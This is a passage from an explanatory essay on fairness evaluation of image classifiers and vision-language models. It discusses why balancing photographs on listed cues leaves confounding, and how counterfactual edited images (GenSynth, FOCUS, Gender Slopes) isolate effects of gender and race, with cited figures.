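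Weinberger sets out the limits of this reply. A résumé carries few signals of race, so changing the name can be enough. But when academics restaged a 2016 US presidential debate with a man playing Hillary Clinton and a woman playing Donald Trump, the actors copied the original words and gestures, and many spectators disliked the male "Clinton" and wondered why he smiled so much. Perhaps gender did not explain the original reactions, or perhaps a fair test would have had to make him smile less. If every gesture might need changing, there is no clear difference between changing a person's gender and changing everything about them.

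A photograph is an intermediate case between the résumé and the debate. It contains many signals, including face, hair, clothing and posture, but the classifier receives only the image. An evaluator can compare its outputs for two specified images, and the difference is a definite number whatever gender turns out to be. The measurement is therefore still meaningful, and the objection applies to the inference from "the output changed when this face changed" to "this is the effect of gender".

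Weinberger also warns against giving up causal tests altogether. An employer may reject an applicant out of personal dislike, and legal protection against racial discrimination requires some way to distinguish the two motives. *Causal Agnosticism About Race* takes a middle position, arguing that race often fails to meet the conditions for calling something a cause, so it is reasonable to withhold judgment about whether it is one. An evaluator of classifiers can do much the same by naming the cues that changed. A report could give the difference in output when only the face changes, the difference when hair and clothing change too, and the total gap in the unaltered photographs. Readers who disagree about which cues count as part of gender could then each find the figure relevant to their question.

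## Why balancing on listed factors leaves confounding

To measure a direct effect from ordinary photographs, an evaluator has to make the groups' backgrounds alike. Nobody can list all the cues that would have to match (Premise 4). How much this matters depends on how much the unlisted cues contribute to the measured gap.

### What joint balancing achieves

Joint balancing makes two factors independent by changing how much each combination of them counts. Schrouff and colleagues write the balanced distribution as

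Q(X, Y, Z) = P(X, Y, Z) × P(Y)P(Z) / P(Y, Z)

where X is the image, Y the label, Z another factor such as the background, and P the original distribution. The fraction is the same weight as in the kitchen and office example, with the label in place of gender. Developers can apply it by weighting images, dropping images from common combinations or repeating images from rare ones.

Balancing works well for a factor that researchers have named. Schrouff and colleagues trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or larger than 5. They replaced the top of each image with red or blue noise, and in the unbalanced training set 95% of the images with one of the colours belonged to the same class. Networks trained on this set were right 93.7% of the time on similar images, but only 71.7% of the time when colour and digit were unrelated and 38.0% on the worst combination of the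 two. Training on balanced data raised the last two figures to 88.0% and 83.6%, and the researchers could no longer recover the colour from the networks' internal representations.

Their experiment balances training data to stop a model from learning a cue, while a fairness evaluator balances test photographs to stop a cue the model already uses from producing a gap. Both use the same weights, but if the list omits a cue, the model may learn it during training, whereas in testing the cue's effect stays in the measured gap.

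### An unlisted whiteboard

Suppose some of the offices in the earlier example contain whiteboards, which the evaluator has not recorded. Whiteboards appear in 75% of the men's office photographs and 25% of the women's. A classifier that ignores gender assigns "manager" to 90% of photographs with a whiteboard, 50% of other office photographs, and 10% of kitchen photographs.

| | Labelled "manager" in offices | In kitchens | Overall, as photographed | Overall, rooms balanced |
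|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 60% | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Men | 80% | 10% | 66% | 45% |

Balancing the rooms cuts the gap from 46 points to 10. The remainder is the share of office photographs, multiplied by the whiteboard's effect on the output and by the difference in how often whiteboards appear:

0.5 × (0.90 − 0.50) × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.10

Now take a second classifier that ignores whiteboards and favours men in offices, labelling 80% of the men and 60% of the women there as managers. An evaluator who recorded only gender, room and output would get the same table for both classifiers. Collecting more photographs with only these details recorded would not help, because the evaluator still would not know what else was in each room.

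Balancing can even move the result further from the direct effect. If 70% of the women and 50% of the men were in offices, the first classifier would label 45% of each group as managers. The gap would be zero because the women's more frequent office photographs would offset their lack of whiteboards. The direct effect is also zero, since the classifier ignores gender. Balancing the rooms so that 60% of each group is in offices removes that offset. The classifier then labels 40% of the women and 52% of the men as managers, so it appears to favour men by 12 percentage points.

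### Endless cues and empty cells

The list of possible cues is endless, as Joo and Kärkkäinen noted, and some cues are hard to annotate. In their 2025 study of gender benchmarks, Hirota and colleagues tested only four kinds of cue and mentioned composition, overlaid text and photographic style as others that might matter.

Even a short list of factors can produce more combinations than a dataset has photographs. Ten factors with four possible values each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, or cells, to balance for each group. The version of FACET that Hirota and colleagues used has 28,785 photographs, of which 7,009 show women. Even if each of those 7,009 fell into a different cell, more than 99% of the cells would contain no women, and an evaluator can compare women and men only in cells that contain both. Six factors would give 4,096 cells, with an average of fewer than two photographs of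 women per cell.

The evaluator could instead balance each factor separately. Ten factors with four values each require matching only 30 proportions, since the fourth proportion for each factor follows from the other three. But this leaves combinations of factors unbalanced. *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* (Hirota, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a man with a dog, a pizza and a couch. Together, these objects can indicate gender even if each one is equally common with women and men.

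Balancing each object separately can leave combinations of objects unbalanced. Suppose half the photographs of men and half the photographs of women contain a dog, and the same is true of a couch. In the men's photographs, the dog is always on the couch, so half show both and half show neither. In the women's photographs, the two never appear together. Each object is equally common in both groups, but a classifier that responds to a dog on a couch will treat the groups differently.

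In Hirota and colleagues' general formulation, resampling can make p(a | g), the probability of attribute a given group g, equal for every group, but only for labelled attributes. It does not guarantee this equality for an unlabelled attribute, or for a combination that includes one.

Computer-generated images can cover many more combinations of factors. In *BLURD*, Repasky, Dick and Abbasnejad render three-dimensional models of people, then use an image generator to make them look like photographs. They can control 17 factors, including age, race, hair colour, background and camera angle, and they released 1.7 million images that vary nine of them. Covering every combination of all 17 would take about 17 billion images even if each factor had only four values.

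Control over the listed factors is also imperfect. When the generator had only a text description, the colours of the shirt, hair and background often bled into one another. The researchers reduced this by also giving it the rendered picture and measurements of the picture's depth, surfaces and colours. Even so, the design balances only the factors they chose, while the generator fills in unspecified details.

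### Models trained on balanced data

Several experiments have tested what models learn from data that is only partly balanced. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) studied models that exaggerate the associations in their training data. In imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with actions, women are shown cooking twice as often as men, but trained models predicted cooking three times as often for women as for men.

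To measure this more generally, Wang and colleagues trained a second network, the attacker, to guess a person's gender from a photograph's labels alone. They call its accuracy leakage. A model's mistakes make its labels noisier and gender harder to guess, so they randomly corrupted the true labels until these were as inaccurate as the model's. The amplification is then

Δ = λ_M(a) − λ_D(a)

where λ_M is the leakage from the model's outputs, λ_D the leakage from the corrupted true labels, and a their shared level of accuracy. The researchers removed training photographs until every label was equally common with women and men. Chance is 50%.

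| Training data | Men / women | Leakage from true labels | From corrupted labels | From model outputs | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 16,225 / 6,601 | 67.7% | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 points |
| COCO, balanced | 3,078 / 3,078 | 53.2% | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 points |
| imSitu, original | 14,199 / 10,102 | 68.3% | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 points |
| imSitu, balanced | 7,342 / 7,342 | 54.0% | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 points |

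Balancing nearly removed the link between gender and the true labels but did not reduce amplification. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models used unlabelled cues. If children often appear in cooking scenes, a model may treat a child as a sign of cooking. Because children appear with women more often than with men across the dataset, the model will then predict cooking too often for women, even if the dataset shows equal numbers of women and men cooking.

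The result does not establish that explanation. The attacker received yes-or-no labels from the dataset but unrounded scores from the model, which contain more information. A model might score handbags slightly higher in every photograph of a woman without ever predicting a handbag. It could also pick up gender from the person rather than the background. Balancing also reduced the leakage from the model's outputs by about 7 points on COCO, though by only 2 on imSitu.

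In their digit experiment, Schrouff and colleagues added the unlisted cue themselves. They put a green cross in the top left or top right of each image, with its position related to the digit, and balanced only the colour of the noise. Accuracy was 76.9% on images like those used in training, but 64.7% when neither colour nor cross was related to the digit, and 55.5% on the worst combination. Error rates differed much less between red and blue images than they had without balancing, so balancing had largely dealt with the colour, but the cross still lowered accuracy.

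When the researchers added a second remedy for colour, penalising the networks for outputs that depended on it, accuracy on the worst combination fell to chance. They suspect that the networks then relied entirely on the cross.

A different failure occurs when one visible cue depends on both of the balanced factors. In another version of the experiment, the noise had one colour when the digit's class and the second factor were both 0, and another colour in the other three combinations. Balancing made the class and the second factor independent, but the first colour still appeared only with class 0. When the researchers tested the networks on images without this rule, overall accuracy was 67.2% and accuracy on the worst combination was 0.0%. These results would be expected if the networks assigned class 0 to every image with the first colour. They would then get one of four equally common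 combinations entirely wrong, and about 90% accuracy on the other three would give an average of about 67%.

Clothing could cause the same problem in photographs of people. If only female nurses wore a certain uniform, the uniform would indicate both gender and occupation, even if a developer balanced the numbers of female and male nurses.

Schrouff and colleagues found a milder failure when they trained a model to recognise blond hair in real photographs of celebrities. About half of the women but 7% of the men in the collection were blond. Training on a balanced sample raised accuracy on the worst combination of gender and hair colour from 31.4% to 67.4%, still well below the overall accuracy of 83.9%. A better starting model raised the two figures to 72.6% and 87.4%. No other annotated attribute was strongly related to blond hair in the balanced sample, so the researchers suspect either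 an unrecorded cue or many weak ones acting together. Serianni and colleagues also suspected an unlabelled cue behind the association between blond hair and gender.

### Balancing backgrounds without a list

Hirota and colleagues (2024) compared resampling with a method that needs no list of background cues. They masked the person in each COCO photograph and used an image generator to fill the gap once with a woman and once with a man, so every background, whatever it contained, appeared equally often with women and men.

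They trained models to recognise objects and measured leakage much as Wang and colleagues had. They also masked the people in test photographs and counted how often the models guessed each gender. A ratio of 1 means equal numbers of guesses. The results for a ResNet-50 were:

| Training data | Precision in recognising objects | Leakage above true labels | Ratio of gender guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
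| Original | 66.4 | 13.4 | 6.3 |
| Rare combinations repeated | 62.6 | 9.7 | 3.8 |
| Common combinations removed | 58.3 | 12.2 | 2.0 |
| Original plus generated people | 66.9 | 8.1 | 4.6 |
| Generated people only | 66.0 | 7.5 | 1.1 |

Resampling reduced both measures but made the model worse at recognising objects. Using only generated people brought the ratio close to 1 with almost no loss of precision. The ratio also depends on how many women and men the training data contain, so it doesn't measure the effect of backgrounds alone.

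Some leakage remained even with generated people, who differ in more than gender. The new women and men may be holding different things even when their backgrounds are identical. The generator produced 30 versions of each person, and the researchers kept the one that best matched the text description and the original photograph's objects and colours. Human raters judged held or nearby objects similar to those in the original in only 57% of the selected pictures, and their colours similar in 46%. Without this selection, the figures were 9% and 7%.

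Combining original and generated pictures introduced a new cue. COCO contains more men than women, so most of the people added to balance it were generated women. A model could then treat traces of the image generator, which no ordinary list of objects and settings would include, as a sign of "woman". To test this, Hirota and colleagues regenerated a random body part, such as a hand, in each test photograph. The ratio of "man" to "woman" predictions fell from 3.7 to 1.5 for a ResNet-50 trained on the mixture, and from 3.2 to 0.6 for another model. For a ResNet-50 trained only on generated people, it hardly changed (1.9 to 1.8).

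### What detailed annotation can explain

Xiang and colleagues, most of them at Sony AI, built the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) to record more of the relevant factors. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, who consented, were paid and described themselves. The dataset records 71 attributes, including pronouns, ancestry, hairstyle, pose, lighting, weather and camera distance. Outlines mark parts of the body and clothing, and 33 points mark features such as the eyes and feet.

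The team paid about $308,500 for 28,703 photographs, from which it chose the final set, and about $450,000 for checks, legal work and a data platform. These costs come to roughly $74 per published photograph, excluding researchers' salaries.

Xiang and colleagues used regression and decision trees on the annotations to find which features went with errors, and traced several gaps between groups to particular features. One face detector did worse on people who use "he" than on people who use "she", partly because bald heads made faces harder to find. Programs that check whether two photographs show the same person were less accurate for people who use "she", whose hairstyles varied more between pictures. Programs that divide a face into parts did worse on older people, largely because of grey or white facial hair.

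FHIBE also helped researchers investigate a contradiction between datasets. Person detectors were more accurate for people with darker skin on FHIBE, but for people with lighter skin on FACET. Accuracy was related to pose, embraces, the shape of the photograph and the number of visible body points. For one detector, the difference between skin tones was not statistically significant among photographs with many visible body points. This suggests that hidden body parts account for much of the gap, though a real difference is also harder to detect in a smaller set of photographs.

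These are associations, and whether to remove them is a separate decision. For example, adjusting for baldness could be over-adjustment if an evaluator counts baldness as part of looking male. Regression doesn't need photographs of every combination of features, because it estimates each feature's contribution from photographs that differ in other ways, but the evaluator has to make an assumption about how the contributions combine.

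FHIBE is still far too small to balance everything it records. Its 16 types of scene, 6 lighting conditions, 7 kinds of weather, 3 camera positions and 5 camera distances form 10,080 combinations, about as many as there are photographs. Dividing people by age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups with a median of 9 photographs, even before dividing them by setting. However many attributes the dataset contains, researchers can use it to attribute a gap only to those that someone recorded.

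### Which unlisted cues can matter

Even if the list of cues is endless, the list of confounders need not be, because of the product rule from the first kitchen and office example. An evaluator can ignore the colour of the door handles if it is the same for women and men or has no effect on the output.

Lighting in FACET, for example, does not predict gender. In Hirota and colleagues' 2025 study, the strongest brightness change moved the gap by at most 0.05 points for any of the six chatbots, while masking 30% of the objects moved one chatbot's gap by 0.89 points. The brightness change was fairly mild, but an evaluator with limited time would still do better to annotate FACET's objects than its lighting.

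A short list, like Meister and colleagues' 14 most gendered objects, may therefore remove most of the confounding, but the effects of unlisted cues can still add up. Suppose five unlisted cues are each 10 percentage points more common among men, and each raises the output rate by 20 points. If their effects add, together they produce a 10-point gap. Each cue contributes only 2 points, so none would stand out in a search for a single large confounder.

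### Bounds on an unlisted cue

An evaluator can also ask how strong an unlisted cue would have to be to explain a gap. Suppose a 10-point gap remains after balancing and the classifier does not respond to gender. If a single cue is responsible, and is either present or absent, then

(difference in how often the cue appears) × (its effect on the output) = 0.10

In the balanced collection, the whiteboard appears in 37.5% of the men's photographs and 12.5% of the women's, a difference of 25 points. It raises the output rate from 50% to 90%, which is the 40-point increase needed for a cue with that difference to explain the gap in output rates between men and women.

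Suppose tests show that no single cue changes the output rate by more than 15 points. For one cue to explain a 10-point gap between men and women, it would have to be 67 points more common in one group, appearing with, say, 80% of the men and 13% of the women. An evaluator who looked through the photographs would probably notice a difference that large.

To cover many cues at once, the evaluator can treat the entire background as a single factor. If the classifier ignores the person, the weighted-average rule gives

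gap ≤ (highest output rate − lowest output rate) × D

The rates are for different backgrounds, and D measures how much the two groups' backgrounds differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. With equal numbers of women and men, the best guess of gender from the background is correct with probability (1 + D)/2. The accuracy of a gender classifier that sees only the background therefore gives an estimate of D without a list of cues.

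In Hirota and colleagues' results for PHASE, such a classifier was 66.3% accurate, which gives a D of 2 × 0.663 − 1 = 0.326. On the same photographs, the chatbot Qwen2-VL answered "Yes" 3.8 percentage points more often for men. For backgrounds to explain that whole gap, its rate of "Yes" answers would have to vary between backgrounds by at least 3.8/0.326, or about 12 points. Backgrounds could easily have that much influence, so the bound does not rule out this explanation. A 30-point gap would require a difference of about 92 points, which is much harder to believe.

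If the gender classifier missed some of the differences, the figure of 12 points is too high, because with a larger D, a weaker response to backgrounds would be enough to explain the gap. Such bounds are most useful for large gaps. Most of the chatbot gaps in that study are under 4 points, and modest confounding could explain them.

### Automated search for unexpected cues

Software can also look for cues that an evaluator didn't think to list. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, describe a method for models such as CLIP that rank images against a text. One program writes a caption for every image in a collection, and a language model extracts the objects, descriptions and settings mentioned. After merging terms with the same meaning, such as "TV" and "television", the method compares how often each appears in the top results and in the whole collection:

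Δ(e) = share of top images mentioning e − share of all images mentioning e

It reports a term only if resampling the images suggests that the difference is unlikely to be chance.

Captions contain errors, but the researchers prove that these need not reverse the result. Suppose the caption program includes the word "whiteboard" for 60% of the images that contain one and 5% of those that don't. If whiteboards appear in half of the top images and a fifth of the collection, the true difference is 30 points. The expected difference in the captions is (0.60 − 0.05) × 30 = 16.5 points, smaller but with the same sign. The proof assumes that the error rates are the same among the top images as elsewhere. If the program were more likely to include the word when a man was present, and the top images mostly showed men, the captions could show a difference where none existed.

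When one model searched FairFace, a collection of face photographs, for "person", images captioned as showing an Asian woman were 18.7 points more common among its top results than in the whole collection. Ties, which could matter in an evaluation of gender bias, were over-represented by 6.2 points. Parent and colleagues repeated the search on a second collection of faces, and 14 of 15 associations had the same direction. Some were much weaker, however. The figure for "shirt" fell from 6.1 points to 0.4.

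The researchers also tested whether the terms they found could predict which images a CLIP model would rank in its top 5%. With 16 terms, the average AUC was 93%. However, the predictions used CLIP's own measure of how well each image matched each term. The results show that the terms together reproduce much of CLIP's ranking, but not that any one term causes it.

SPELUNKA identifies cues associated with a high rank, but to find confounders, an evaluator would also need to know which of those cues differ between women and men. The same captions could be used to check this, giving a list of cues that meet both conditions of the product rule. The list would still omit anything that captions rarely mention, such as the traces of an image generator or the faint pixel patterns in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment. Parent and colleagues add that their method doesn't judge whether an association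 is harmful.

### The version of "impossible" that survives

Premise 4 is true if it means that no evaluator can prove a list complete. The two "manager" classifiers produced identical results for gender and room, so those records could not show whether the 10-point gap came from gender or from whiteboards. Adding whiteboards to the list would settle that case, but the same doubt would remain about any other unrecorded cue.

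A balanced comparison may still be informative, and some evaluations may be able to separate a person from a background. A large gap that survives balancing on the main cues may be too big for any plausible unlisted cue to explain. An evaluator could also photograph people against randomly assigned backgrounds, which would balance every feature of the background on average, including those nobody had thought of. It would not balance hair, clothes or posture, which people would bring with them. The impossibility therefore applies only to the procedure of taking photographs as they were found, balancing the recorded cues and treating the remaining gap as the effect of the protected attribute.

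## Photographs edited to change only the person

An evaluator who cannot balance every background can instead compare two images with the same background. The images in such a counterfactual pair are meant to differ only in the protected attribute of the person shown. For example, one might show a man and the other a woman at the same desk in the same office, with the same whiteboard and window light. These details match even if no one has labeled them.

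Pairs of edited photographs can distinguish the two "manager" classifiers that gave identical results by gender and room. One responded to whiteboards, which had not been recorded, and the other favoured men in offices. When each office scene appears once with a man and once with a woman, the first classifier gives both versions the same label, so the gender gap is zero. The second labels 80% of the male versions and 60% of the female versions "manager".

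### Why a pair needs no list of backgrounds

For N scenes, the evaluator calculates

average difference = (1/N) × Σ [f(scene i with a man) − f(scene i with a woman)]

where f is the classifier's output. Each scene appears once in each group, so everything in it is equally common for women and men, including combinations such as a dog on a couch. In the notation that Hirota and colleagues used for resampling, repainting the person gives, for any image attribute a and group g,

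p(a | g) = p(a)

whether or not anyone has labelled the attribute.

The equation holds only for attributes outside the repainted area. Inside it, the editing program may change more than the evaluator asked for. If the effects add, then

difference in output = effect of the attribute + effect of everything else the edit changed

Nobody can list everything in the second term either, so the enumeration argument still applies, but to a much smaller part of the picture. The evaluator also has more ways to check it, such as subtracting one image from the other to see where they differ or repeating the test with another editing program.

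### Facial skin and four commercial services

Joo and Kärkkäinen made one of the narrowest edits. They collected 64,500 photographs of people in 129 occupations from Google's image search, then used a neural network to make each face more feminine or masculine. The network stored gender separately from the face's other features, so the researchers could change it and rebuild the face. They held attributes such as smiling and apparent age constant, and pasted only the facial skin back into the photograph.

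"Gender Slopes" tested services from Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai on seven versions of each face, with the gender setting running from −2 (most feminine) to 2 (most masculine). For each label, the study divided its frequency at every setting by its frequency at the neutral setting, then fitted a straight line to these ratios. The line's slope measures the service's sensitivity to the edit.

| Service | More frequent for feminine faces | More frequent for masculine faces |
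|---|---|---|
| Google | Fashion model (−0.262), nurse (−0.073) | Blue-collar worker (0.056), engineer (0.038) |
| Amazon | Nurse (−0.031) | Attorney (0.113), executive (0.055) |
| IBM | Television reporter (−0.155), nurse (−0.046) | Scientist (0.254), radiologist (0.082) |
| Clarifai | Secretary (−0.273), receptionist (−0.268) | Film director (0.342), surgeon (0.087) |

If IBM's service labelled 100 of the neutral faces "scientist", a slope of 0.254 means that it gave the label to roughly 75 of the same set of faces at −1 and 125 at 1, the two ends of the range of faces in the network's training data. The background cannot explain this difference, because it was the same in every version of a photograph.

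The slopes are relative, so a steep one can come from a rare label that changed on only a few photographs. Joo and Kärkkäinen also listed only labels with a slope steeper than 0.03 in either direction and a p-value below 0.001. The services can return thousands of labels, so the table shows that they respond to gender for some labels, but not how typical those labels are. A few labels are also gendered words, such as Clarifai's "waiter" and "repairman", which became more common for masculine faces and may have been used correctly.

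The services generally responded less to edits of race. One of the largest effects was that IBM's service assigned "President of the U.S." and "first lady" more often to faces edited to look Black. Photographs of Barack and Michelle Obama in its training data could explain this. If so, the classifier was responding to race but not following the usual stereotype about status.

### Generated faces and human raters

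In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues generated the whole face, using a model that turns a list of numbers into a picture. They asked people to rate a sample of the faces, then used the ratings to work out which changes to the numbers would make hair longer or skin darker. They adjusted these changes so that altering one attribute would disturb the others as little as possible.

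The researchers produced 1,000 grids of eight faces, covering every combination of two skin colours, two hair lengths and two genders. Because the generator sometimes failed to produce the intended face, people rated every face again, and the researchers used those ratings as the correct answers. After discarding unsuitable pictures and faces that looked too young, they had 5,335 images.

They tested two classifiers that label a face as female or male. On real portraits of members of parliament, both made the most errors on dark-skinned women. On the generated faces, skin colour had a negligible effect, while hair length, facial hair, make-up, age and gender all mattered. The real portraits included almost no light-skinned women with short hair, so an evaluator could easily mistake an effect of hair length for an effect of skin colour. Muthukumar and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion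 about skin colour by lightening and darkening real portraits.

The generator also introduced new confounders. It often added a beard when the researchers lengthened a man's hair, and earrings when they changed a dark-skinned man into a woman. The raters had recorded facial hair, so the researchers could adjust for beards in a regression. They could not do the same for earrings, which the raters had not recorded. A classifier could have used earrings to recognise dark-skinned women, which would have hidden some of the errors the test was designed to find.

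Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan, in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, applied the method to programs that judge whether two pictures show the same person. They made six versions of each of 100 starting faces, one for each combination of three races and two genders. They then varied the pose, lighting, age and expression of each version, producing 10,200 images, and turned everything except the head white. A generated face has no true identity, so nine people judged each of 48,000 pairs. They dropped the two highest and two lowest scores for each pair and averaged the other five. They collected 555,000 judgements in all, including ratings of single faces.

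All three programs tested made the fewest errors on White faces. The human raters' judgements did not differ significantly between groups. This is evidence against the explanation that the generator gave Black and East Asian faces less variety, since that should have made different people harder for the raters to tell apart too. A racial gap can therefore appear without any background. This doesn't conflict with the earlier result on skin colour, because the task was different and the edits changed facial features as well as skin.

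### Repainting the whole person

In *Leveraging Diffusion Perturbations for Measuring Fairness in Computer Vision*, Lui, Chia and colleagues replaced the whole person but kept the rest of the scene. They generated pictures of chefs, doctors, firefighters, mechanics and pilots, masked the person in each, and had an image generator fill the gap four times, once each with a Black, Caucasian, East Asian and Indian person. They kept a set of four images only if a separate classifier recognised all four intended races. The final dataset has 24,000 images. In a sample of 4,000, human reviewers found no obvious defect 85.1% of the time and agreed with the intended race 91.0% of the time.

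With ten easy labels, four vision-language models were at least 92% accurate, and their accuracy differed little between races. The researchers then gave each occupation eight similar labels, such as "chef" and "line cook". Overall accuracy was 6.1 points lower for Black people than for Caucasians, and 3.2 points lower for East Asian and Indian people. In the combined results of two CLIP models, the models called Black chefs "line cook" about twice as often as they did Caucasian chefs.

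The generator also repainted the clothes, so it might have given Black chefs plainer uniforms, and the models might have responded to the uniforms. Lui and colleagues inspected samples of the errors and found that most of the misclassified people looked similar to the correctly classified Caucasian ones. This makes clothing a less likely explanation, but they did not compare the uniforms systematically.

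Their summary score has a different weakness. For each set of four images, they calculate the standard deviation of the probability given to the correct occupation, and then

fairness = 1 − median standard deviation across the sets

A model that ignores race would still score 0.85 if random details of each repainted person typically moved its probabilities by 0.15. That is within the range of the three CLIP models' scores on the difficult labels, 0.835 to 0.884. Repainting each scene with four people of the same race would show how much of the variation comes from repainting alone. The accuracy gaps are better evidence, because random differences tend to average out over thousands of images.

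### GenSynth and the skew that remained

Smith and colleagues took the 11,541 COCO photographs that showed a single person with a gender label. They cut out the rectangle around the person, prompted an editing program to turn the person into a woman or a man, and put the edited rectangle back. Four prompt wordings, two genders and two edit strengths gave 16 candidates for each photograph.

Many edits failed, so the researchers filtered the results automatically. For each edited person, they used CLIP to find the 50 most similar pictures. They accepted the edit if more than 8% of those pictures were real photographs and more than half showed the intended gender. They kept a scene only if it had at least one accepted edit showing a woman and one showing a man. The resulting dataset, GenSynth, contains 7,946 images of 3,973 scenes.

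They then searched the images with their gender-neutral captions and calculated MaxSkew as in Hirota and colleagues' 2025 study, but compared each gender's share of the top results with its share of the whole collection instead of with 0.5. The table compares GenSynth with a set of original photographs of the same scenes that has equal numbers of women and men.

| Model | Originals, top 25 | GenSynth, top 25 | Originals, top 100 | GenSynth, top 100 |
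|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| CLIP-clip | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| DebiasCLIP | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| OpenCLIP, 400 million pairs | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| OpenCLIP, 2 billion pairs | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

Smith and colleagues conclude that the gender bias measured in these models comes largely from scenes and other associated cues rather than from gender itself. They base this on two results. The word-counting search, which had no access to gender, was about as skewed as CLIP on ordinary COCO photographs, and the five models scored almost the same on GenSynth, between 0.22 and 0.24 for the top 25.

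The word-counting result shows that scenes alone could produce a skew as large as CLIP's, and GenSynth allows a direct test of whether they did. CLIP's skew in the top 25 was 0.27 on the original photographs before balancing, 0.26 after balancing and 0.23 on GenSynth. Half the images in GenSynth show women, so a skew of 0.23 corresponds to a split of about 63 to 37 (0.5 × e^0.23 ≈ 0.63), compared with about 65 to 35 on the balanced originals.

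A search method that used only the unedited background would give both versions of a scene the same score, so they would appear next to each other. Its top 25 would contain 12 complete pairs and one extra image, a split of 13 to 12 and a skew of 0.04. Its top 100 would contain 50 complete pairs and have no skew. CLIP's skews of 0.23 and 0.18 must therefore come mostly from the edited rectangles.

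Random flaws in the edits cannot explain scores that high either. Suppose one version of a scene ranks higher because the program happened to preserve a tennis racket, and this is equally likely for the woman and the man. Each unpaired result is then equally likely to be female or male, so the skew should be no higher than for a random ranking, about 0.14 in the top 25 and 0.07 in the top 100. CLIP's skew is higher, which points to a systematic difference between the female and male edits. This could be gender itself or something the program adds with it, such as the pink clothes and beards that Smith and colleagues mention as possible stereotypes.

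The size of CLIP's skew is less certain, because the researchers used CLIP both to choose the images and as one of the models they tested. The filter favoured people whose gender CLIP could classify easily, which may have increased the skew. When they filtered with a different model, DINO, only 571 scenes remained, and CLIP's skew was 0.15 in the top 25 and 0.12 in the top 100. A skew of 0.12 is still a split of about 56 to 44, but the smaller collection makes these figures hard to compare with the main results.

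GenSynth better supports the narrower claim that scenes affect comparisons between models. CLIP-clip is a version of CLIP without the components most closely related to gender. In the top 100, it scored 0.05 lower than ordinary CLIP on the balanced originals but only 0.01 lower on GenSynth. Much of its apparent advantage disappeared once women and men appeared in the same scenes.

### FOCUS and REFLECT

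Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, tested chatbots on photographs edited with a newer program, Google's Nano Banana Pro. They chose eight photographs for each of six occupations: CEO, doctor, cook, nurse, teacher and lawyer. The program gave each person ten faces, one for each combination of five races and two genders. They instructed it to keep the clothes, pose, expression, lighting and background the same, and to change hair only where the new face required it. The dataset, FOCUS, has 480 images.

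REFLECT consists of three tasks that use these images. The researchers ran it on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, DeepSeek-VL2 and Llama 3.2 90B, but they report results for only four of these on the first task and three on the last. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not apply to newer models.

**Choosing between two faces.** Chen and colleagues showed the model two versions of the same photograph and asked which person appeared to have a higher income, which appeared better educated, or which it would feel more comfortable asking for directions. Ten versions form 45 pairs, so 48 photographs give 2,160 comparisons per question. They asked each question twice, with the images in opposite order, and kept the comparison only if the model chose the same face both times. The table shows how far, on average, the results for each pair of groups were from an even split.

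| Model | Income | Education | Asking for directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 points | 42 points | 18 points |
| GPT-5 | 42 points | 39 points | 22 points |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 39 points | 18 points | 26 points |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 38 points | 25 points | 29 points |

A distance of 43 points means an average split of 93 to 7. With 48 comparisons per pair of groups, random choices would produce a distance of about 6 points. The models tended to choose men for income and women for directions. For income, they often rejected Black women regardless of the other face's group.

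These differences are large partly because the two images were otherwise nearly identical, so even a slight preference could decide every comparison. The prompt also included an instruction to imitate people's intuitive judgements, including stereotyped ones, so the answers may reflect stereotypes the model has learned rather than how it would treat people in a normal task. They still show that changing a face can change the output when the scene stays the same.

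Chen and colleagues discarded 1,246 of 6,480 comparisons, or 19.2%. The discard rate was 13.4% for income, 9.4% for education and 35.0% for directions. Explicit refusals made up 87.3% of the discards, and the rest were inconsistent choices. Counting every discarded income comparison as a tie would reduce a distance of 43 points to about 38, if the same discard rate applied to that model. The results on directions are less reliable because far more comparisons are missing, and the share retained differed by about 11 points between races.

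In the second task, each model saw an image of one person and chose that person's salary band or level of education. The models generally assigned higher salary bands to men than to women, and to White people than to most other groups. Which gender received higher levels of education depended on the model.

The researchers also compared Gemini's answers on FOCUS with its answers on VisBias, an earlier collection of unedited photographs. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the answers for a group have the same distribution as the answers for all groups combined.

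| Group | Salary, VisBias | Salary, FOCUS | Education, VisBias | Education, FOCUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Men | 11.7 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 0.8 |
| White | 6.8 | 2.6 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Black | 19.4 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Asian | 12.6 | 3.1 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| Latino | 11.5 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Middle Eastern | 25.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Every salary figure is lower on FOCUS than on ordinary photographs, as expected if differences between scenes caused much of the divergence on the latter. But the two collections show different people and situations, so the drop can't be attributed to backgrounds alone. For education, the figures for Black, Latino and Middle Eastern people are higher on FOCUS, so uncontrolled photographs may have hidden part of the model's response to those faces.

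In the last task, which was closest to a real decision, the model received an occupation, a short biography and a face, and had to recommend a salary. Each of the 80 images for an occupation appeared with the same 50 biographies, which gives 24,000 recommendations per model across all occupations. The researchers tested for effects of race and gender separately in each occupation.

| Model | Occupations with a significant race effect | Occupations with a significant gender effect |
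|---|---|---|
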